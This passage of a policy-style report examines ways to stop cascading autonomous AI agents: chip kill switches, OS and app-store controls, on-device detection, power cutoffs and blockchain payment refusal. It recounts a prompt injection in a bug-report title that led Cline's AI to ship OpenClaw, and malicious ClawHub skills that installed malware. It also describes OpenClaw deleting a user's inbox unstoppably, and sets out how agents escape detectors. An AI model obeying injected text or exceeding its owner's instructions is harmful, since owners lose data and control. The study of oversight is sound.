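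The bill was once also meant to prevent chips from starting up if they were not properly licensed, a goal that Reuters attributed in May 2025 to one of its backers, Representative Bill Foster.

The deadlines have become longer too. According to Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), the 2025 version gave the department 180 days to introduce the basic mechanisms, while the current version gives it a year. Rehman adds that stronger mechanisms might now not be compulsory until about four years after the bill passes. Rehman, who has no legal training, also objects that inspections need only be "periodic". A company that knows the date can move smuggled chips back in time for the visit.

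The industry disputes whether tracking would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says that Nvidia's representatives privately responded, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster's account is plausible because location checks need only software and a key that many data-centre chips already have.

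### Licences that expire

Some researchers want chips that need permission to keep working. In 2024 Aarne, Fist and Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, proposed a secure module on each AI chip that would check for a valid operating licence. The issuer would renew the licence periodically, and a chip without a current one would slow down or stop. The same year, RAND researchers described a related design in which each licence covers a set amount of computation. No government requires either design, and no manufacturer is known to sell AI chips that work this way.

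How useful such a licence would be in a cascade depends on how long it lasts. Suppose every chip needs a new licence every 30 days, with renewal dates spread evenly, and the issuer stops all renewals when a cascade begins. After an hour, 1 chip in 720 would have stopped. The average chip would run for 15 days after the cascade began.

Licences that last an hour would cut the average time left before expiry to 30 minutes. But every chip would then need regular contact with the issuer, and a fault at the issuer could stop chips in hospitals, banks and research laboratories within the hour, along with those running agents. The issuer also would not know which chips were running agents unless the chips' owners reported it.

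Remote disabling would avoid the wait, because the issuer could immediately send a stop command to a particular chip. In 2022, Russian troops took farm machinery from a dealer in Melitopol, Ukraine, and someone locked it remotely after it reached Chechnya. That worked because the dealer knew exactly which machines were missing, but nobody has a similar list of the machines that agents are running on.

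### Drivers, firmware and the mining limiter

Software is the only way to add a control to cards that people already own. The control could go in the driver, which lets the operating system use the chip, or in the firmware, which is stored on the card. Nvidia and its competitors release updates regularly. Owners can usually decline them, and a card keeps working with its old driver, although some updates arrive with operating system updates.

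Nvidia once used these tools to restrict what people did with their own cards. In early 2021, cryptocurrency miners were buying so many graphics cards that gamers couldn't get them. Nvidia designed its new RTX 3060 to detect the calculations used to mine Ethereum and run them at half speed. It promised not to limit cards it had already sold. Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally removed the restriction in a test driver, and by May 2022 mining software could bypass it completely.

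An agent would be harder to single out than Ethereum mining, which repeats one distinctive calculation. A model that controls an agent does the same arithmetic as a model that translates a letter, and a graphics card can't detect whether a program will use the output to make a purchase. A limiter that slowed the agent would also slow every other language model on the card. The mining restriction lasted long enough to suggest that such limits can hold for months against people with a financial reason to break them, but it applied only to new cards.

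### Nvidia's objection and the reply

In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, contained a way to track it or shut it down. Nvidia said it did not. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, explained why the company opposes any built-in kill switch.

Reber argues that a hidden control is a permanent weakness, because whoever discovers it can use it. Hospitals, power grids and financial systems run on the same chips as AI models, so one stolen key could shut down far more than the government meant to. Reber's example is the Clipper chip, a 1993 encryption chip whose keys the US government would have held. Researchers found flaws in it, customers did not trust it, and the government gave up the plan. Reber accepts features such as remote wiping of a lost phone, because the owner chooses to use them,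 but compares a kill switch in a chip to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

Aarne and colleagues had already answered much of this. They argue that on-chip controls need neither secret monitoring nor back doors. The mechanism could be public, and outside experts could try to break it before it went on sale. Much of the technology is already used in phones and data-centre chips to block unauthorised software. They accept that current versions are not secure enough against a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip, and they call for more research before governments rely on these controls.

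Publishing a kill switch's design answers the objection to secrecy, but the key could still be stolen. A key that can stop a million chips is worth stealing even if everyone knows it exists. The issuer could require several organisations to approve each command, which would make theft and abuse harder but also slow the command. Location checks carry much less of this risk, because someone who broke into the system could learn where chips are but could not turn them off. This is one reason they have got further in Congress than kill switches, but it also means they could not interrupt a cascade.

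## App stores, operating systems and software repositories

A chip runs whatever the operating system starts, but the operating system can block one program and let the others run. The maker of the operating system may therefore be able to stop just the agent. Apple has a lot of this power over an iPhone, while nobody has much of it over a typical Linux server.

### How a program reaches a machine

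App stores check programs before listing them, using automatic scans and human reviewers. People also download programs from websites and software repositories, which may check little or nothing.

Most developers of commercial software also sign their programs. The signing tool computes a short fingerprint of the program's files and signs it with the developer's secret key. The maker of the operating system, or a company it trusts, issues a certificate that links that key to the developer's name. When someone opens the program, the operating system can check that the files still match the fingerprint and that the certificate is valid. A valid signature shows who published the program and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the program is safe.

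If a developer misuses a certificate, the issuer can revoke it. Systems that check for revocation then refuse to start anything signed with that certificate, including programs already installed. Built-in malware scanners compare the files on a machine with a list of known malicious programs and disable or delete any that match, whether or not they are signed. Automatic updates go further, because they let a developer replace the code on millions of machines, often without asking the owners.

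Revoking a certificate is quick but affects everything signed with it. In January 2019 Apple revoked the certificate Facebook used for its employees' iPhone apps, because Facebook had also used it to give the public an app that collected their data. This disabled that app and the ones Facebook's staff used to check shuttle times and lunch menus. Apple restored the staff apps about a day later. In October 2020 HP mistakenly revoked the certificate for some of its older Mac printer software, and customers' printers stopped working.

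### Five systems compared

| System | Installing from outside the official store | What the maker can do to an installed program |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone | Not possible for most people in most countries | Revoke its certificate so that it no longer opens |
| Android | Possible, with growing restrictions | Disable or delete it |
| Mac | Possible, with warnings if Apple has not scanned the program | Revoke its certificate, or delete it if it is known malware |
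| Windows | Possible, with warnings about unfamiliar programs | Quarantine or delete it through the built-in antivirus software |
| Linux | Possible | Usually nothing, except update packages that the distributor itself supplied |

Android's scanner, Play Protect, checks every app on a phone once a day, wherever the app came from, according to Google's *On-device protections*. It deletes the most harmful apps and disables less harmful ones, which the owner can turn back on. A daily check is too slow for a cascade, unless Google can make phones scan sooner.

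Microsoft once removed a legitimate program from other people's computers. In 2013 malware called Sefnit installed Tor, a tool for anonymous browsing, on millions of Windows machines without their owners' knowledge. Microsoft began removing those copies about two months later and cleaned roughly two million machines. It could leave Tor in place for people who had chosen to use it, because Sefnit had installed its copies in a distinctive way.

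Apple and Google have the most control over phones, where self-hosted agents are least likely to run. OpenClaw usually runs on a Mac, a Windows computer or a Linux server. Code signatures are also less useful for stopping an agent on these machines, because OpenClaw is a set of scripts that run inside Node.js, a general-purpose program that many other applications need. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) points out that a signature on a program like Node.js identifies its publisher, not what the program is doing. Revoking that signature to stop OpenClaw would stop the other applications too.

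### ICEBlock

Removing an app from a store is a weaker measure than any in the table's last column, but it is the one governments ask for most often. On 2 October 2025, Apple removed ICEBlock, an iPhone app for reporting sightings of US immigration officers, from the App Store. Grantham-Philips, O'Brien and Chan (2025) reported that Apple and Google blocked downloads of such apps hours after the Trump administration demanded ICEBlock's removal. Apple said it had acted on information from law enforcement about safety risks. Sellers (2026) reported that Apple gave a similar explanation a year later and referred to a fatal shooting at an immigration office in Dallas.

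People had downloaded ICEBlock more than a million times before Apple removed it, and those copies kept working. Combs (2025), in *ICEBlock developer 'on the case' after Apple removes app from store*, quotes the developer, Joshua Aaron, telling users not to delete the app or reset their phones. Tsai (2025), in *ICEBlock Removed from the App Store*, supposed that these copies would get no updates and could not move to new phones. Since ICEBlock had no website or Android version, Tsai expected the removal to end the service eventually. Similarly, if an agent were removed from a store, new users could not install it, but existing users could keep running it for months.

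Government pressure of this kind now carries a legal risk in the United States. A judge found that officials had probably violated the First Amendment by pressing for the removal of Eyes Up, an app that archives immigration enforcement activity. The government settled the case in November 2026, according to AppleInsider's *Trump administration backs down after pushing Apple to pull ICE tracking app* (2026). It agreed to stop pressing Apple and Meta over the app, and the judge's order became permanent, according to Focal News' *Trump administration backs off effort to censor Indiana man's ICE monitoring app* (2026). The case was about speech, so it might not protect an agent disrupting a market. Still, a company asked to remove an agent might want a formal order first, which would take longer than an informal request.

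### Developer verification on Android

Google is extending its control to sideloaded apps, which come from outside its own store. Under new rules, developers have to prove their identity to Google and register their apps, or most people will be unable to install them. According to Google's *Android developer verification*, the company's analysis found that malware was more than 90 times as common among sideloaded apps as in its own store.

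Android's developer verification rules took effect in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand on 30 September 2026 (Keverenge, 2026, *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*). So far they cover only seven participating stores, including Google Play and Samsung's Galaxy Store. Apps downloaded directly from a website are still exempt. Google will begin the worldwide rollout with the same stores in January 2027 and extend it to every install source over several months (Pogorelec, 2026, *Android developer verification will reach every install source*). Google says that registered apps already account for more than 99% of installations.

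People can still install unregistered apps, but they have to change a setting, restart the phone and wait a day. Google intends these steps to protect people from scammers who hurry their victims. In an Android Authority poll, 82% of respondents called the process overkill or said it made Android less open, though people who answer such a poll are probably keener on sideloading than most.

Verification gives Google a name to contact and makes it harder for a banned developer to come back under another name, but it doesn't include a review of what an app does. Google's *Frequently asked questions* describes checks when apps are installed or updated, but not when they run. If an agent's developer lost their registration during a cascade, the copies already on phones would probably keep working, but most could not receive an update, even one that fixed the problem.

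### Package registries and model hosts

Much of the software that agents use doesn't come from app stores. Developers get reusable components from package registries, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Removing a package from a registry stops new downloads without deleting existing copies. But some machines download packages again each time they build or start a program, so a removal can affect them within minutes.

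Removing a package from a software repository can accidentally do a lot of damage. In March 2016 a developer withdrew left-pad, an 11-line npm package that added spaces to text. Thousands of projects depended on it, often indirectly, and many could not be built until npm restored the package about two and a half hours later.

In September 2025, GitHub interrupted a chain reaction of infections in npm, the package registry it owns. A worm called Shai-Hulud stole the publishing credentials of developers who installed an infected package, then used them to release infected versions of those developers' own packages. GitHub removed more than 500 packages and blocked uploads containing the worm's known code. It could do this because every new infection passed through its registry, much as every E-Mini order passed through one exchange in 2010. In November, a new version of the worm infected hundreds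 more packages.

Removing a model from a host such as Hugging Face mainly affects new downloads. In August 2024 the AI company Runway deleted its Hugging Face pages, including the one for the popular image model Stable Diffusion 1.5. Programs that fetched the model from that page stopped working, but those with a saved copy were unaffected. Others soon uploaded the model again.

### Malicious skills on ClawHub

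OpenClaw's users can extend it with skills from ClawHub, a public collection. A skill is a folder of instructions in ordinary language, sometimes with scripts, that tells the agent how to do a task such as managing a calendar. The agent may run the scripts with its owner's privileges.

In early 2026, Koi Security checked 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found that 341, about 12%, were malicious. Most belonged to a single campaign, ClawHavoc, and asked users to install a supposed prerequisite that was actually malware, often a program that steals passwords. Manifest's *The Claw Market Map, Q1 2026* (2026) lists the security tools that appeared in response, including an integration with the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. ClawHub also began to hide any skill that more than three users had reported. This rule works quickly, but a few people acting together could use it to hide a harmless skill.

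Removing a malicious skill from ClawHub protects people who have not yet installed it, but leaves the copies in other users' folders, where their agents can still read them. Deleting those copies would not remove the password stealer, which is a separate program, or recall the passwords it has already sent. Users have to clean their machines and change their passwords themselves. In a cascade caused by a skill, removing it from ClawHub would stop new agents from joining, but no one could stop the agents that already had it unless OpenClaw added a way to disable installed skills remotely.

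An attack on Cline, an AI coding assistant, had similar after-effects. According to Krebs on Security (2026), an attacker hid an instruction in the title of a bug report that an AI system at Cline processed automatically. After exploiting further weaknesses, the attacker got a malicious package into an official Cline update, and thousands of systems installed OpenClaw without their owners' consent. Cline withdrew the update after about eight hours, but this did not remove OpenClaw from machines that already had it. Antivirus companies could perhaps remove these copies selectively, as Microsoft did with Tor, if they can distinguish them from copies people installed on purpose.

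### Recognising an agent on its own machine

Unlike an ISP, software on the machine can detect which program opened a connection and what else that program is doing. Canale and Soulis tested how well this information identifies agents by running their program, Agent Detector, on one Windows laptop.

Canale and Soulis built 12 synthetic agents. Most kept a connection open to a real AI service and sent harmless commands to a shell, the program that carries out typed commands. None got answers from a real model. The test also included 3 AI components that were not agents, such as a program that called a model but had no tools, and 9 harmless workloads. Three of these workloads were lookalikes, which ran the same scripts as agents but connected to services unrelated to AI. The others included ordinary developer tasks. The researchers ran everything five times.

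They compared Agent Detector with two rules based only on behaviour. Both rules flag a program that has an encrypted web connection and has started a shell. One applies to any program, and the other only to programs that run other code, such as the Python interpreter and Node.js.

| Detector | Agents found in most runs, out of 12 | Harmless workloads flagged, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour rule for interpreters | 9 | 4 |
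| Behaviour rule for any program | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

Both rules flagged all three lookalikes and an ordinary software installation. They could not have done otherwise without missing agents. If *a* is an agent, *b* is its lookalike, and β stands for everything a detector can observe about a program's behaviour, then

β(*a*) = β(*b*), so *f*(*a*) = *f*(*b*)

for any detector *f* that uses only β. Agent Detector also uses identity. It has a list of 184 entries for AI services and checks whether a program is connected to one of them before it considers the shell. It flagged all three AI components as well, as it was designed to do.

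The perfect score overstates how well Agent Detector would work elsewhere. Canale and Soulis had corrected the detector after seeing its mistakes on some of the same workloads, and they scanned each agent within seconds of its start. The detector found two of the 12 agents in only three of the five runs. When Canale and Soulis repeated the whole test with administrator rights, it found 11 of the 12.

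Timing matters most for agents that are active only now and then. In a separate experiment, one agent called its AI service every ten seconds and closed the connection after five. Agent Detector found it in 15 of 40 scans at random moments. If scans were independent, the chance of catching this agent at least once in five attempts would be

1 − (25/40)⁵ ≈ 0.90, or about 90%.

A scan took about 0.15 seconds, so a machine could run one every minute. The standard hourly schedule would miss many short cascades.

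### Local models and the owner's control

Agent Detector loses its best evidence when an agent uses a local model, because the agent doesn't contact an AI service. The test included one such agent, with a stand-in for the model server. Both behaviour rules missed it because it had no encrypted external connection. Agent Detector found it in every run, but only because the server used Ollama's default port. The detector can also recognise the names of some common libraries for running models, and it found a test program that way. A local model on an unusual port, run with unfamiliar software, could escape both checks.

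A real agent with a local model would still open encrypted connections to shops and other sites, so the behaviour rules might flag it, along with harmless programs that behave like it. One artificial agent is too little evidence to estimate how often either method would work.

Agent Detector also missed an agent running inside a virtual Linux system on the same laptop, and one that ran for five seconds and stopped before the scan. Canale and Soulis designed it for company laptops, where an IT department controls what runs. They accept that such a detector "cannot win against a determined local administrator". On a home computer, the administrator is usually the person who installed the agent.

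The device is therefore the best place to recognise an agent if the owner cooperates or someone else manages the machine. Microsoft already offers companies a tool that finds certain local agents by name, including OpenClaw, and can block one of them. It could build something similar into home versions of Windows, but that would mean scanning every owner's machine for software they may lawfully run. Canale and Soulis warn that even hourly reports of an active agent form a record of when a person works with it.

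An owner can stop an agent without software to detect it, but may need to be at the computer running it. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, watched OpenClaw delete messages from an inbox and could not stop it from a phone. "I had to RUN to my Mac mini," Yue wrote, according to Krebs on Security.

### The CrowdStrike update

A forced update can change millions of machines remotely. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike showed how fast this can happen and how expensive a mistake can be. Its Falcon software runs in the most privileged part of Windows so that malware cannot easily switch it off. CrowdStrike regularly sends it small files that describe new kinds of attack.

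At 04:09 UTC that day, CrowdStrike released a file that made Falcon try to read a 21st input value when the program supplied only 20. Falcon tried to access memory it should not have accessed, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later. By then, Microsoft estimated, it had crashed about 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers.

Withdrawing the file did not fix the machines that already had it. Many crashed at every restart before they could download the correction, so technicians had to delete the file machine by machine. About 99% of the affected systems were back by 29 July, ten days after the crash. Airlines, hospitals and banks lost service. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft. Divided among all the machines that crashed, that is about $635 each, without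 counting anyone else's losses. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and put its cost at $500 million.

The faulty file would have stopped everything on those machines, including any agents. An update meant to stop only agents would have to recognise them, which raises the difficulties that Canale and Soulis found. It would also have to come from a company whose software is on the agents' machines. CrowdStrike sells mainly to businesses, so few agents on home computers would receive its updates, but Microsoft and Apple can update most home computers that run their systems.

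CrowdStrike had tested the file with a faulty checking program and then sent it to all its customers at once. It now releases such files in stages and lets customers delay them. If the first stage goes to 1% of machines and lasts an hour, a similar mistake would crash about 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million. But a cascade that lasts less than an hour would be over before the other 99% received an update meant to stop it. To stop it in time, a company would have to send the update to every machine at once, taking the same risk CrowdStrike took in July 2024.

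## Electricity

Cutting the power to a machine stops every program on it, so nobody has to identify the agent's software first. The electricity company can do this without access to the computer or help from its owner, but it needs to know which supply to cut. Whether it can identify that supply depends largely on how much power the agent uses.

### From 4 watts to 260 megawatts

The small computers that people bought to run OpenClaw use little electricity. Apple's *Mac mini power consumption and thermal output (BTU) information* lists the basic M4 model at 4 watts when idle and 65 at most, and the M4 Pro model at up to 140. The larger desktops in Apple's *Mac Studio power consumption and thermal output (BTU) information* draw up to 295 watts. A gaming PC with one RTX 4090 graphics card, which Nvidia rates at 450 watts, probably draws about 600 watts while it runs a model.

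An average US household uses about 852 kilowatt-hours of electricity a month, according to The National (2026), which is an average of about 1.17 kilowatts. Utility Dive describes a planned AI data centre in Texas that would draw 260 megawatts, about as much as 220,000 such households.

| User of electricity | Power |
|---|---|
| Mac mini (M4), idle | 4 W |
| Mac mini (M4), maximum | 65 W |
| PC with one RTX 4090, running a model | about 600 W |
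| Average US household | about 1,170 W |
| AI data centre in Texas | 260,000,000 W |

### What the meter shows

A smart meter typically records how much energy a home uses in each 15- or 30-minute period. If a PC runs a model for a full half-hour, it adds

0.6 kW × 0.5 h = 0.3 kWh

to the reading. A 1.5-kilowatt fan heater adds the same amount in 12 minutes. If the PC runs the model for only ten minutes, it adds 0.1 kWh, as much as a 200-watt games console does in half an hour. A Mac mini working flat out for ten minutes adds about 0.01 kWh, less than 2% of what an average US household uses in that half-hour.

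With readings taken every second, it would often be possible to tell a heater from a computer, but telling a language model from a video game would be much harder because both can keep the same graphics card busy.

A large data centre can't blend in like this, because it needs its own high-voltage connection, which the grid company plans long in advance. Henry's *Large Load Update* reports that 80 of the data centres and cryptocurrency mines seeking a connection in Texas are each expected to draw more than a gigawatt. Texas also requires mining sites above 75 megawatts to register their location, owner and demand if they can switch off at least a tenth of their load, according to Power Magazine's *Texas Mandates Cryptomining Registration, Power Demand Reporting, to Bolster Grid Reliability*. But a data centre's meter shows only total consumption, so the electricity company can't tell which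 of the data centre's customers are running agents.

### Disconnecting one home

Many smart meters contain a switch that lets the utility cut power remotely, usually within seconds or minutes of sending the command. The US Energy Information Administration counted about 119 million smart meters in 2022, or 72% of the country's electricity meters, though not all of them have the switch.

The law slows attempts to cut off a household's electricity. In Texas, a supplier normally has to give at least ten days' notice before disconnecting a household for nonpayment, and it can't do so during extreme weather. Disconnection without notice is allowed for a dangerous electrical fault or theft of electricity. A household that pays its bill and runs an agent fits neither case, so the utility would probably need a court order or a new law to disconnect it.

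The switches are also a security risk. Anderson and Fuloria, two Cambridge computer scientists, warned in *Who Controls the Off Switch?* (2010) that an attacker who took over a utility's command system could black out millions of homes. An agency would need much the same control to disconnect thousands of AI agents quickly.

### Cutting off a district

When demand threatens to exceed supply, a grid operator can order utilities to cut power to customers who haven't agreed to be cut off, which engineers call firm load shed. Control-room staff do this in minutes by opening the breakers on selected feeders, the local lines that each serve hundreds or thousands of customers. Automatic relays can do it in under a second if the grid's frequency falls too far. Utilities try to spare feeders that serve hospitals, and rotate the cuts so nobody is without power for long.

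Operators have this authority to keep the grid from collapsing, and a cascade of shopping agents would not normally threaten the grid. A 2015 federal law lets the US energy secretary issue emergency orders after the president declares a grid security emergency, but the law covers dangers to the power system itself, such as cyberattacks or an electromagnetic pulse. Cutting power to a district to stop agents from disrupting a market would need another legal basis.

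### Texas's law on large users

Texas has gone further than most places in preparing to cut off data centres. The governor signed the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025) on 20 June 2025, according to the law firm Bracewell (2025). The law deals with large electricity users in three ways.

Customers connected to high-voltage transmission lines after 31 December 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility reduce their load during firm load shed (involuntary power cuts to protect the grid). The law exempts critical industrial customers and critical natural gas facilities. Once the grid operator, ERCOT, has used nearly all its other options, it can also have some new or expanded sites ordered to run their backup generators or cut consumption. This applies to sites above a threshold, normally 75 megawatts, whose generators can meet at least half their demand. ERCOT must also set up a service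 that pays willing users of at least 75 megawatts to cut back in an emergency, with at least 24 hours' notice.

In July 2026 the state's utility commission applied the law to the 260-megawatt data centre planned beside a wind farm. The site must be able to shed its full load within 30 minutes in a grid emergency, and the utility can physically disconnect it. ERCOT should give an hour's warning when practicable. Utility Dive reports that the developer, Crusoe, and the site's future operator argued that taking everything offline was disproportionate, but the commission disagreed. The commission was more flexible about new connections in general. In September it dropped a proposed non-refundable fee and extended some deadlines, according to *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026).

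Texas will have the breakers and procedures to stop a data centre within thirty minutes, which is fast enough for a cascade that lasts an afternoon but too slow for one that develops in five minutes. Officials could lawfully use these powers only in a grid emergency, not just because a data centre was running troublesome agents.

### Batteries and generators

Cutting off a data centre's grid power doesn't necessarily stop its computers. Batteries typically carry the load for the first few minutes while diesel generators start, and the fuel on site often lasts a day or more. Chris Talley of GridTracker told Utility Dive that the July order effectively requires enough backup capacity to run the whole site off the grid for a meaningful time, though Talley called this an "untested assumption". If Talley is right, a rule that makes data centres easier to disconnect will also make them better able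 to run without the grid.

At home, a laptop can run for hours on its battery, though running a model drains it much faster. A household battery that stores 13.5 kWh, a common size, could keep a Mac mini working flat out for more than eight days:

13.5 kWh ÷ 0.065 kW ≈ 208 hours

The agent also needs an internet connection, so the router and the ISP's local equipment must stay on. The blackout across Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 took hours to have its full effect on Portugal's internet use. Cloudflare saw traffic there fall by about half at once and by about 90% over the next five hours, probably as batteries in phones and mobile masts ran down.

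### China's mining ban

No government is known to have cut off electricity to stop AI agents, but several have done it to stop cryptocurrency mining. Bitcoin miners run computers that compete to solve a puzzle by trial and error. The winner adds the next group of transactions to the blockchain and earns new bitcoins. The network's hashrate is the number of guesses these computers make per second, so it indicates how much computing power is being used for mining.

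China was the largest Bitcoin mining country when a committee of its State Council announced a crackdown on 21 May 2021. *The Challenge of Regulating Dirty New Industries* (George, Han and Salvo, 2026) describes how provinces carried it out. Yunnan announced on 12 June that it would cut miners' electricity, and six days later Sichuan ordered power companies to immediately stop supplying them.

The global hashrate fell by 38% that month, according to *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021). *Bitcoin mining* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2022) reports that the hashrate reached its lowest point on 27 June and had almost fully recovered by 21 December. Much of the mining moved abroad. The centre estimates each country's share from the internet addresses of miners who use certain mining pools, which are groups that combine their computing and share the rewards.

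| Country | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 0% | 21% |
| United States | 17% | 35% | 38% |
| Kazakhstan | 8% | 18% | 13% |
| Russia | 7% | 11% | 5% |

Kazakhstan soon had power shortages of its own and began to act against unregistered miners.

The zero for China is misleading. China's reported share jumped to 22% in September, and the Cambridge centre thinks this was too fast for miners to have rebuilt so much and that many had instead kept mining and hidden their location. By October 2025 China had 14% of the world's Bitcoin mining, according to a Reuters story carried by GulfBase (2025).

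George and colleagues compared electricity use in China's four main mining provinces with the rest of the country before and after the ban. They used the Cambridge centre's location data to identify the main mining areas, but not to measure exactly how much mining each one had. They found that the ban cut consumption by 4,679 gigawatt-hours a month, or 0.59% of China's total. That is an average of about 6.4 gigawatts, roughly what 25 data centres like the one in Texas would use. Higher consumption in US mining states offset about a third of the cut. The hashrate recovered much more fully, perhaps because miners also moved to other countries and newer machines do more work per kilowatt-hour.

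The study also covers Ethereum, which ended mining in September 2022. Some of its miners switched their graphics cards to other currencies, which reduced the electricity savings by about 30%. Agents also run on general-purpose hardware. George and colleagues note that AI companies can move work between data centres without moving any machines, so shutting down one site may just shift its agents to another.

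### How officials found the miners

Fortune reported in October 2021 that China's economic planning agency had told local officials to look for abnormal power use. Inner Mongolia asked the public to report cryptocurrency mining sites (Tang, *China’s cryptocurrency crackdown sees Inner Mongolia call on public*).

Internet records helped officials find the smaller mining operations. The Block's *China's escalated crypto mining crackdown sparks a new round* (2021) describes how officials traced connections to known mining pools, with help from state-owned ISPs. Some suspected miners got a phone call from their ISP, then a visit. Jiangsu province found more than 4,500 internet addresses linked to mining, a fifth of them inside public bodies, schools and enterprises. Mining at these addresses used about 260,000 kWh a day, an average continuous draw of about 2.4 kilowatts per address, or twice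 that of a US household.

Iran shows how much a search like this can miss. In May 2021, Fortune reported that about 85% of the country's cryptocurrency mining was unlicensed and that the government used informants to find machines in places such as homes and mosques. In June 2022, the government cut power to 118 licensed mining farms, but illegal mining continued, according to Blockworks' *It's Over 9,000*. The cut affected registered miners because officials already knew where they were.

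Illegal miners in Iran mostly hid their operations instead of moving abroad. The head of Tehran province's electricity distributor said in late 2025 that about 427,000 mining devices nationwide were drawing more than 1,400 megawatts, WANA reported. The campaign against illegal mining had seized 1,465 devices in Tehran province, and Iran International put the year's seizures in Markazi province at 445.

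Even the total is uncertain. Iran International reported that national demand fell by 2,400 megawatts during an internet outage in the June 2025 war, and that the state power company attributed this to more than 900,000 illegal devices going offline. That is over twice the later estimate. But the war also closed offices and drove people out of Tehran, so mining probably does not explain the whole drop.

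### Why agents are harder to find than miners

A mining machine earns money every minute it runs, so its owner has a reason to keep it at full power day and night. An agent works when it has a task. Suppose a Mac mini runs its model 10% of the time and idles for the rest. Its average power is

0.1 × 65 W + 0.9 × 4 W ≈ 10 W

which comes to about 0.24 kWh a day. The average mining address in Jiangsu used about 240 times as much. An agent on a gaming PC would use more, but so do people who play games.

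Many miners also connected to a few well-known pools, which gave the ISPs a list of destinations to check. Even with these advantages, officials in China and Iran took months to find small miners and still missed many. Agents with local models, by contrast, visit the same shops and websites as everyone else.

### The value of lost load

If a government can't find the homes running agents, it could cut power to the whole district. Economists estimate the harm from an outage using the value of lost load, which is what customers would pay to avoid losing a unit of electricity, or the compensation they would want for losing it. Economists usually state this value per megawatt-hour (MWh).

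Suppose a utility cuts off 100,000 homes for six hours, each using the US average of 1.17 kilowatts. The electricity not delivered is

100,000 × 1.17 kW × 6 h ≈ 700 MWh

The consulting firm Brattle, in a 2024 study for ERCOT, estimated the value of lost load in Texas at $35,685 per MWh. The cut would therefore cost about $25 million, or $250 per home. If 1 home in 1,000 ran one of the agents, the cost would be $250,000 for each agent shut down, assuming none had a battery.

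The Texas value is an average that includes businesses, which usually lose more per MWh than households do. London Economics, another consulting firm, estimated in 2013 that British households valued lost electricity at roughly £7,000 to £12,000 per MWh. At those values, the same cut would cost £5 million to £8 million. That range is too low for a district that also contains shops, clinics and offices. Both studies rely heavily on surveys about hypothetical outages, and their averages don't reflect the danger of a six-hour cut to someone on a home ventilator.

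### Blackouts in Texas and Iberia

In February 2021, extreme cold shut down power stations across Texas while demand for heating soared. ERCOT ordered utilities to cut up to 20,000 megawatts to keep the grid from collapsing. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days, according to the federal investigation. The state health department attributed 246 deaths to the storm, about two thirds of them to the cold and others to causes such as carbon monoxide poisoning and failed medical equipment. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated the economic losses at $80 billion to $130 billion. The power cuts caused only part of these deaths and losses, because the storm itself also did harm, such as through burst pipes and icy roads.

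The 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal is a better guide to the effects of a short outage in mild weather. Most customers had power again within a day, but press reports linked at least seven deaths to the blackout, including people poisoned by generator fumes. Spain's main employers' association estimated the country's losses at €1.6 billion.

A deliberate power cut could last longer than planned. Texas utilities had meant to rotate the outages among neighbourhoods, but many had no others left to switch off because they had to cut so much load while sparing the feeders that served hospitals and other critical sites. Some of the cuts also hit gas facilities that supplied power stations, which made the electricity shortage worse.

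## Blockchain validators and those who can freeze funds

The people and companies that run a blockchain can refuse an agent's payments, but its computer, power supply and internet connection keep working. Refusing payments affects only agents that transact on that blockchain, not those that send email, pay by card or use a different chain. Most blockchains are public, so anyone can see within seconds which address paid which. This is clearer evidence than ISPs or power companies have, although it doesn't show whether a person or an agent controls an address.

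### From wallet to finality

Suppose the agent pays for the spare part on Ethereum, a large blockchain that also runs smart contracts, which are programs that can hold and move money. The agent pays in a stablecoin, a token that its issuer promises to exchange for a dollar.

The wallet software signs the payment and sends it to an access server connected to the Ethereum network. Operators can run their own server, but many use one run by a company such as Infura or Alchemy. The server passes the payment to other computers, which keep it in a pool of transactions waiting to be added to a block.

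Every 12 seconds, Ethereum's software picks a validator at random to propose the next block. *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (Heimbach, Ferreira Torres and colleagues, 2023) explains how validators can leave the choice of transactions to specialists called builders. A builder selects and orders transactions to earn as much as possible, then sends the block to a relay. The relay shows the validator a summary and the builder's offer, but releases the contents only after the validator has signed. This keeps validators from stealing the builder's profitable trades, but it also keeps them from checking the block for a particular payment before signing. A validator can influence the contents only by choosing which relays to use or by building the block itself.

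Other validators then vote on the block. Their votes count in proportion to their stake, the currency they have deposited and can lose if they break the rules. Voting runs in rounds of 32 blocks, or 6.4 minutes. A payment normally becomes final after about 13 minutes, once validators with two thirds of the stake have approved two rounds in a row.

| Who refuses | What happens to the payment |
|---|---|
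| Access server | It does not enter the network through that server |
| One computer with a waiting pool | Almost nothing, because thousands of others pass it on |
| Builder | It waits for another builder's block |
| Relay | It waits for a block from another relay, or one that a validator builds itself |
| Proposing validator | It waits for the next proposer |
| Validators with most of the stake | It never enters the chain, if they also reject other validators' blocks |
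| Stablecoin issuer | It can enter a block, but no money moves |

Access servers are an easy place to block users because a few companies run the popular ones, but mistakes there affect many people. In March 2022 Infura changed its settings to comply with new sanctions and accidentally cut off users in Venezuela.

Builders are even more concentrated. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *MEV in Binance Builder* that the two largest builders made 85% to 90% of Ethereum blocks. On BNB Smart Chain, which the crypto exchange Binance launched, two builders made more than 87% of the blocks.

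### How long a refusal delays a payment

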